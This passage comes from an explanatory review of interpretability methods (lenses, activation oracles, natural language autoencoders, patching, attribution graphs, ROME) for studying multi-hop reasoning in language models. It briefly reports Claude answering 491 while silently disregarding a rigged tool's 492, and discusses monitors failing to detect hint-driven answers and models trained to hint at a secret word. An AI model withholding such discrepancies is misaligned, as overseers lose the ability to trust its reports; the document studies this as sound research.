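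Both tests record only the direction of a change. If the probability of "Stevie" rises from one in a million to two in a million, that counts the same as a rise from 10 to 90 percent. The results therefore show that the expected connections exist more often than chance would predict, but not that they determine the answer. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded for 46 percent of prompts when the song changed, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Two independent tests with success rates of 71 and 64 percent would both succeed about 45 percent of the time, so the combined figure adds little evidence that the two hops form a single process.

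The averages also hide large differences between kinds of question. For prompts about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the first-hop test succeeded at least 92 percent of the time in every model when the anthem changed, and the second-hop test at least 82 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues found strong evidence of both hops in up to 23 percent of their 52 kinds of question. They looked for only one route to the answer, one layer at a time, so a model that spread the computation over several layers could score poorly.

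If a model works through the hops in order, the bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions with two to four hops. They used Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), which copies a hidden state into a placeholder word in a second prompt and lets the model continue the text. An entity counts as decodable from the hidden state if it appears in the continuation.

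The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on questions where it correctly answered both the full question and each of its single facts. It compares the average earliest layer at which the first bridge entity could be decoded from the subject (the named thing the question starts from) with the earliest layer at which the answer could be decoded from the last word.

| Question | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last word |
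|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Liu and colleagues found that on two-hop questions the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected, but on four-hop questions the answer appeared before even the first bridge entity. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from later hops and possibly the answer itself, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the relevant ones.

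The result is a good reason not to assume that longer chains follow the same order as two-hop ones, but it is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer. A question that ends by asking for a continent has only a few plausible answers, so Patchscopes could elicit the right one from an early layer before the model had connected any facts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that outputs from shallow layers are noisy, and the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained after they filtered out suspicious ones. But "decodable" means only that the model named the entity when it continued a different prompt, so the layers in the table may not be where the model found each entity when answering the original question.

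### Verbalizers and the information in the prompt

Patchscopes is a simple verbalizer because it turns a hidden state into text without any training. Other verbalizers are language models trained for the job. The most general of these are activation oracles, which are trained to answer arbitrary questions about hidden states (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*).

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the target. It reads a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After an early layer, the hidden state $h$ at each placeholder becomes

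$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $v$ is a hidden state from the target. The rescaling gives $v$ the same length as $h$, so that states from any layer have a similar effect. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. These included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the hidden states.

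A verbalizer's answer is useful evidence about the target's intermediate reasoning only if the verbalizer read that answer from the target's hidden states rather than working it out itself. For example, a verbalizer that receives hidden states from the web prompt and reports "spider" may have read "spider" from them, or it may have recovered the words "spins webs" and inferred the animal itself.

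In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) define privileged information as information that is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their first experiment tested for it by comparing two verbalizers with an ordinary copy of the same model that was given only the original text, not any hidden states. The experiment used facts such as a country's currency and an athlete's sport.

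| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Reading the text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither verbalizer did better on average than the model that read the text. These benchmarks, which earlier studies had used to show that verbalizers work, therefore can't establish that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target model's processing. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's hidden states. On most of the tasks, answering from the reconstructed text was about as accurate as using the trained verbalizer, so a verbalizer could have answered by recovering the input text from the hidden states.

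To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained only the target on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. In the version with entirely fictional names and attributes, the verbalizers got every question wrong. After Li and colleagues also trained the verbalizers' underlying model on these facts, the verbalizers got some questions right, but they did so even with a target that hadn't been trained on the facts. Averaged over six attributes, the trained verbalizer's accuracy was 0.24 with a target that had been trained on them and 0.27 with one that hadn't. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses, but a faithful verbalizer should still have been less accurate with the target that lacked the facts.

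In response to an earlier version of this study, Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test with 100 invented people whose attributes were unrelated to their names. They gave the target only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle's training had included neither these people nor a target that had learned about them. For the open models, it answered about 14 percent of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35 percent correctly, but the different training mixtures made no clear difference.

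These answers can't all come from the input or from the oracle's own knowledge, so the reply shows that verbalizers can convey some privileged information, though not that they do so reliably. The targets answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions about the invented people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may have been hard to read from the hidden states by any method. In another test, targets had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that read hidden states.

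Outside such tests, users usually don't know the right answer in advance. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when pressed. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the hidden state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes some of the vagueness to the training questions, which were mostly about details of a prompt rather than the model's reasoning.

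### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, but nobody has a list of the right answers for what a model represents halfway through a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for one. Their method, which they developed at Anthropic, uses two language models. A verbalizer describes a hidden state $h$ in a text $z$, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the hidden state from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared error,

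$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The verbalizer's words are discrete choices, so no gradient can pass through them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning instead. It gets a higher reward when the reconstructor does better.

To judge the result, they compare this error with $V$, the error from always guessing the average hidden state $\bar h$. They call the share of $V$ that the autoencoder removes the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

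$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}.$$

If $V$ is 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its hidden states suggested that it had calculated 491 before using the tool and then gone back to that result. A separate method, which estimates how much internal features affect an output, supported this account. Without that check, the account would have been only a plausible hypothesis.

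The check matters because many of the claims in these descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes figures from the Anthropic work, in which 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about details. Naming a bridge entity is the kind of specific claim that is most often wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several token positions. These error rates apply to claims about the input text, which a reader can check, and claims about the model's thinking may be more or less accurate.

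Successful reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate, because the description only has to identify the hidden state. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify a state and still misdescribe what it does. For example, if a verbalizer always wrote "ant" for states that represent spiders and "spider" for states that represent ants, the reconstructor could learn to reverse the swap. The same ambiguity allows two networks that encode their intermediate results differently to give identical answers.

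*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. Before reinforcement learning, both halves of an autoencoder learn from descriptions in which Claude guesses from the text what a model might be representing. The researchers trained one autoencoder on ordinary guesses and another on guesses they asked Claude to make false. After reinforcement learning, the two had almost the same FVE (0.70 and 0.68), but 7.6 percent of the first one's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7 percent of the second's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the first one's share of plausible claims from 21 percent.

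Some of the reconstruction probably relied on the correct parts of the descriptions. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which is about that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used a small model and little training data. The larger Opus 4.6 autoencoder was much more accurate, but its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so users can't judge from the FVE which autoencoder to trust.

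A stronger test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's hidden state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This supports the edited part of the description, but not the rest.

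Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a reader can learn more from the descriptions than from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blogger, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay writer. The model received either the text or descriptions of its own hidden states from 4 to 8 positions in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

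This result is better than Li and colleagues' result for earlier verbalizers, because the same model did worse with the text alone. But the text did contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when reading only the text. The descriptions therefore revealed something Qwen could infer but didn't report, rather than something no reader of the text could know.

Bazzani and Mossing also looked for signs of multi-step reasoning. They had Qwen answer mathematics problems immediately and checked whether the description just before the answer mentioned a suitable technique, such as Vieta's formulas. The share of descriptions that did rose early in training and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the solution method may not help enough in rebuilding the hidden state, so training replaces it with details that do. Their test also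 accepts any technique that fits the problem and the answer, whether or not the model used it, so it tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

### Information the model doesn't use

Descriptions of hidden states have been least helpful for finding out what caused an answer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether monitors could tell if a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the hidden state. Monitors that read the autoencoder's descriptions recovered little of this information, and giving them the output of a logit lens or an activation oracle instead did not close the gap with the probe. The descriptions had therefore left out information that was easy to extract from the hidden state.

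*Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined the broader question of whether tools that read hidden states help predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. None of the three tools tested improved on predictions from the transcript alone. Their output usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected the two. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tool had been clearly useful for finding out what a model had learned in narrow fine-tuning, so the difficulty seems specific to cause and effect.

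This is difficult partly because hidden states contain much that the model doesn't need for its current answer. Training on ordinary text rewards a model for predicting what comes next, and "spider" is a likely word after a mention of webs. A model could therefore represent the spider even if it got the number of legs from a direct association with webs. Similarly, in the Spanish experiment, the lens decoded "Spanish" from a representation that the task didn't depend on.

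Suppose that two models have the same hidden state after reading the web prompt, with one coordinate for webs and another for the spider. One model computes the number of legs from the spider coordinate, and the other from the webs coordinate. Any probe, lens, or verbalizer gives the same reading for both models because it receives only the hidden state. But if we replace the spider in that state with an ant, the model that uses the spider coordinate answers "6" and the other still answers "8".

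## Changing hidden states to see whether the answer follows

Replacing the spider with an ant is an example of patching. To patch a real model, a researcher first runs it on a second prompt, such as "The number of legs on the animal that builds anthills is", and stores the hidden state from one layer and position. The researcher then runs the original prompt, inserts the stored state at the same layer and position, and computes the remaining layers. If the answer changes from "8" to "6", the inserted state contained something that determines the answer.

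That something may not be the ant. By the last layers, the hidden state at "is" already encodes the answer, so copying it would produce "6" even in a model that had never identified either animal. To make a more specific change, researchers patch a single direction $v$ (of length 1) and leave the rest of the hidden state alone. If $h$ is the original hidden state and $h'$ the one from the second prompt, then

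$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

For example, the first coordinate of a hidden state might represent webs and the second a spider (positive) or an ant (negative), with $h$ at (2, 4) and $h'$ at (0, −4). Patching $h$ along (0, 1) replaces its second coordinate with that of $h'$. The result, (2, −4), still represents webs but now represents an ant instead of a spider. Ablation sets the second coordinate to zero instead, which gives (2, 0).

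Three imaginary models would respond to these changes as follows:

| Where the model gets the number of legs | Spider swapped for ant | Spider removed |
|---|---|---|
| From the spider | 6 | No preference between 8 and 6 |
| Directly from "webs" | 8 | 8 |
| From the spider, or from "webs" if no animal is present | 6 | 8 |

The last model uses the spider whenever it can, but ablation alone would suggest that it ignores the spider. Real models can behave like this too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components took over when an earlier component was ablated.

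A change from "8" to "6" is better evidence than an error after an ablation, because many kinds of damage cause errors but few would produce an ant's leg count. It shows that the patched direction can control the answer on this prompt, though the model may also reach the answer in other ways. If the answer stays at "8", the model may not use its representation of the spider, or it may have a second copy, have used the representation before the patched layer, or represent the spider in a different direction from $v$.

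### Decodable steps that a model doesn't pass on

Arithmetic makes it easier to test whether a model uses what a probe can decode, because researchers can write down the expected steps exactly. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The position of the digit, $D$, counts from the right, starting at 0. The answer is

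$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, both digits of 255 in base 16 are 15, so the answer is 15 for $D = 0$ and $D = 1$. A natural way to evaluate the formula is to compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder.

The models answered 99.83 percent of questions correctly on combinations of $N$ and $B$ absent from their training data. At the position where the model reads $D$, linear probes recovered the expected steps, $B^D$ almost perfectly ($R^2$, the share of variance predicted, was 1.00) and the quotient $N/B^D$ nearly as well (0.96). These results suggest, but do not establish, that the model computes the quotient there and passes it on to the positions where it writes the answer.

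To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the information that the answer positions read from the $D$ position with the corresponding information from another problem. If this information included the quotient, changing $N$ or $B$ in the other problem should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only $D$ differed, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84 percent of the time. So the answer positions were reading which digit to report, but not the quotient.

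The probes had also recovered the intermediate quantities fairly well from randomly initialized networks, in some cases almost as well as from trained ones. Some of what they recovered therefore came from the input and the architecture rather than from anything the model had learned. However, the model could still compute a quotient at the answer positions, where the information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ comes together. Darade and Thorat did not fully work out what happens there.

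### When the bridge entity arrives too late

Patching can also help explain why a model that knows two facts fails to combine them. *Hopping Too Late* tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Patchscopes could decode the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) at the end of the first hop's description ("the performer of Imagine") in 41 to 78 percent of cases, mostly from early layers. The answer tended to appear in later layers, at the last word of the prompt.

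This order suggests a possible cause of failure. Different layers may store different facts, so if the model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that could have supplied his spouse's name may already have run.

The study tested this idea with back-patching, which takes a hidden state from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier layer when the model runs on the same prompt again. For example, moving a state from layer 15 to layer 5 lets the model process it again with the layers in between. The study applied this to two-hop questions that a model had answered incorrectly even though it answered both of the component single-hop questions correctly. Depending on the model and the position patched, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of these questions.

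These figures probably overstate how often lateness was the problem. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and an answer counted as repaired if patching worked for any one pair. With so many attempts, some patches could reach the right answer by luck. Trying equally many unrelated patches would show how often this happens. Back-patching also gives the model more computation of every kind, much as looping its layers would, so a repaired answer doesn't prove that a particular fact was stored too early.

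The direct evidence on timing is mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge entity first appeared later on average in the failed questions than in the successful ones. For Llama 3 8B, it appeared three layers later (11.9 against 8.9). In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier in the failed questions. Lateness may therefore explain some failures, but it can't explain all of them.

### Tracing the route from Dallas to Austin

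Researchers need a hypothesis before they can test it with a patch. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs as a way to generate hypotheses. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers using a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and all later ones. People label the features, for example as "Texas", by looking at texts that activate them.

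Substituting these features for the original feed-forward layers changes the model considerably. In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each layer's output back as an "error node", which has no interpretation. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling at the values from the original run. The outputs now match exactly, and the input to each feature $t$ is a simple sum,

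$$z_t = \sum_s a_s w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term is one edge in the graph. If a "say Austin" feature received 3 from Texas, 2 from "capital" and 1 directly from Dallas, for instance, its total input would be 6, and half of that would come from Texas.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm keeps the most influential ones, typically removing about 90 percent of the nodes while losing 20 percent of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand.

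Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce Austin. It also showed a shortcut that contributed to the same answer.

Matching outputs don't guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and Claude answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude answered with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude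 answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that Claude can get from a state to its capital on this prompt. It doesn't show how much the original answer depended on that route rather than the shortcut, partly because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. Some replacements that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly before the answer changed, and the stronger the activation needed, the less the change reveals about the model's normal processing.

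The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Because the method fixes the attention weights, its graphs can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it.

### The Jacobian lens

The experiment that changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6" used a simpler tool that needs no dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues introduced this tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to a hidden state at layer $\ell$ affects the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones:

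$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so the lens is meant to find directions that make the model more likely to output a word, now or later, in general and not just in one prompt. If $J_\ell$ left its input unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

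Each word has its own direction, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. To exchange "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions in the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden state, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. A state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything outside these two directions stays the same. The exchange happens at every token position.

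They tried this on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each bridge entity with a random alternative of the same kind. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fitted the new entity became the model's first choice. Swaps succeeded on 54 percent of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along directions from the logit lens or tuned lens succeeded substantially less often.

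Researchers can also use the lens on models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models. It shows "spiders" at the top of the list when a Qwen model answers the spider question. Its developers found that swaps in smaller models easily became too strong, and they had to change fewer layers to get the intended result.

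### Checking for an answer hidden in the spider

The "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", and the "ant" direction a little of "6". Swapping the animals would then also swap the answers, without the model having to look up how many legs an ant has. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the bridge entity with swaps of the answer itself at different layers. If the entity swap worked only through a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the entity swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. This makes hidden answers an unlikely explanation for most of the successes, although a median can't rule them out for individual prompts.

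Arithmetic provides a more direct check because the same number can lead to different answers depending on which step it enters. The intermediate results of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 are 21 and 42. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the answer 70 became much more likely, as expected if the model still had to add 7. When they replaced the 21 with 63, 133 became much more likely, as expected if the model still had to double the number and add 7. A direction that pushed the model towards a fixed answer couldn't have both effects.

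A separate experiment in Opus 4.5 located these steps by adding to the hidden states the average difference between states for different values. Changing the 21 about 71 percent of the way through the layers altered the answer, as did changing the 42 at about 79 percent. Changing the final result worked only in the last few layers. But in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the 4 or the 17 along its lens direction had essentially no effect, so the addition of 4 and 17 seems to happen mostly outside the directions the lens can read.

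### A small part with most of the effect

Lens directions may be only one of the ways a model represents a bridge entity, so Gurnee and colleagues built another representation of each entity without using the lens. They averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the same entity through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all entities. They split the result into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

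They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts:

| Part swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Lens part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the entity's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The difference between 61 and 28 percent is less surprising than it looks from the variances, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, whereas variance only measures how much hidden states differ. The last row is more informative. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the entity's lens coordinates in later layers. The remainder therefore seems to have worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new entity into the lens directions.

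### Where the swaps fail

If several functions read the same representation of France, swapping it for that of China should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 such functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps per function. Only 76 of the 192 swaps made the intended answer the model's first choice. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101.

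At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The success rate for month swaps was in between, and animal swaps rarely worked, so the spider prompt is a more favourable example than most of the animal tests. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the answer for the original word.

Swaps were more likely to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the lens. This is partly a consequence of the method, since exchanging two small amounts hardly changes the hidden state. The model may also compute with number words elsewhere, or represent them in different directions from the ones the lens uses. A failed swap doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

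The lens also has directions only for single-token words, so when the intermediate concept is photosynthesis, it can show "phot" but not the complete word. To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" from the hidden states that occur just before the model would say a given word. When they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from "Russian" to "German". The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the original lens became much less successful as words got longer. But someone has to choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate concept.

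To test which other tasks need these directions, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output words to avoid simply deleting the answer. The strongest version reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts from near perfect to near zero. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected.

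Gurnee and colleagues conclude that many routine operations, including recalling a single fact, can bypass the lens directions, but the results for recall aren't entirely consistent. With these directions removed, the model scored well below the smaller, unablated Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself. Choosing between listed answers may require less of the same process. Other components may also have compensated for the ablation in the tasks that seemed unaffected. Performance on math word problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

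The effect of ablating a concept can depend on the instruction. In one test, the model read a sentence that implied France without naming it. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier layers in the range where the lens is informative hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when asked to name a country that the sentence did not describe, the model wrongly gave the implied country about five times as often as it did without the ablation. A researcher who tried only the first question might have concluded that the model didn't use this representation.

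### Patches that activate unused pathways

Patching can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that simply copies its input $x$ to its output. The network has three hidden units and computes

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, since its value is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

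Suppose the input is 8 and we patch in a value from a run where it was 6. The hidden states are (8, 0, 8) and (6, 0, 6). Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives (7, −1, 8). The output is then 2 × (−1) + 8 = 6, as if the input had been 6, but the third unit, which normally carries the input, still contains 8. The output changed because the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, activated the second, which is normally dormant.

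Makelov and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The researchers used gradients to search for a direction that would make the model prefer "John" to "Mary". They measured the percentage of the model's original preference for the right name that each patch removed. At 100 percent the model had no preference, and above 100 percent it preferred the wrong name.

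| Direction patched | Complete direction | Disconnected part removed |
|---|---|---|
| In a feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| In the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly increased the preference instead of reducing it, yet a single direction within that layer seemed to control nearly half of the preference. Most of this effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero. When they ran the same test in the residual stream, most of the effect remained, as one would expect if the model uses that direction. Feed-forward layers are especially prone to such misleading results because the matrix that follows them in GPT-2 Small maps at least three quarters of their dimensions to zero.

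Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The toy network partly supports the first objection, because rotating its coordinates can make the supposedly illusory direction carry the input. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components. Removing the disconnected part is a useful check in either case, since an effect that depends on that part needs more explanation.

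The Jacobian lens is less vulnerable to this problem than a search for any direction that changes the answer. Its directions are in the residual stream, and it derives them from many unrelated texts without using the answer that a later swap is supposed to produce. However, the lens favours directions that can affect the output, and a swap can still push a hidden state outside its normal range. The large loss of two-hop accuracy after ablation suggests that the directions aren't dormant, since removing a dormant direction shouldn't affect the answer.

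### Comparing methods on shared tests

Methods are hard to compare when each is tested on its own examples. A shared benchmark can use tasks with a known intermediate variable, such as the order of two names in a sentence. Researchers use each method to identify where the model might store that variable, then replace the values there with values from other inputs. One possible score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. For methods that select a circuit, researchers can instead measure how much of the model's behaviour remains when only the selected components keep their normal values.

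*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods directly. Its results support attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate how much each component matters without patching each one. They cast doubt on sparse autoencoders as a way to find known causal variables. Sparse autoencoders break a hidden state into many features that are mostly inactive, much as transcoders do for the output of feed-forward layers. This result is a reason to test the features in an attribution graph by intervention, even if their labels sound right, but it doesn't show that transcoders have the same weakness.

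A good score on such a benchmark is most informative about tasks like the ones it contains. This matters because the digit-extraction models solved a task with an obvious intermediate variable without passing that variable along the expected route. A benchmark built on the assumption that they used that route would penalise a method for correctly reporting that the variable was not there.

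## Locating facts by changing the parameters

Changing a model's parameters affects every later run, whereas patching a hidden state affects only one. Researchers can therefore use parameter changes to look for where a model stores a fact. If removing a few parameters stopped a model from answering that spiders have eight legs and changed nothing else, those parameters would be good candidates for where that fact is stored.

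Early work built on the resemblance between feed-forward layers and memory networks. If each fact had its own entry in this memory, researchers could find the entry and delete or overwrite it. In this literature, a neuron is one row of the layer's key matrix $K$ and the matching row of its value matrix $V$.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such entries in BERT, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

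$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha.$$

Because only one neuron changes, the integral equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron is set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the neuron's score is 0.15.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of the prompt. They adjusted the cutoff until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five, so the final average of 4.13 is no evidence that each fact is stored in so few neurons. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. The same changes to neurons chosen for their high activation had almost no effect.

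The neurons clearly influence the facts, but removing them leaves most of the probability intact. The test is also somewhat circular, because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The filter is based on the assumption that all wordings of a fact share the same neurons, so it would discard any neuron that matters for only one wording.

### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise in the vectors for "The Space Needle" makes "Seattle" much less probable. The last run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state to its clean value. The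 indirect effect of that state is

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall properties of the subject as they process the end of its name, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt.

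Tracing identifies hidden states, not parameters, so they tested the hypothesis by writing new facts into a single feed-forward layer. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) takes the vector $k_*$ that the subject's name produces inside the layer and uses it as a key. It then uses gradients to find a value $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer. Finally, it changes the layer's second matrix $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$:

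$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and its inverse limits the damage to other facts.

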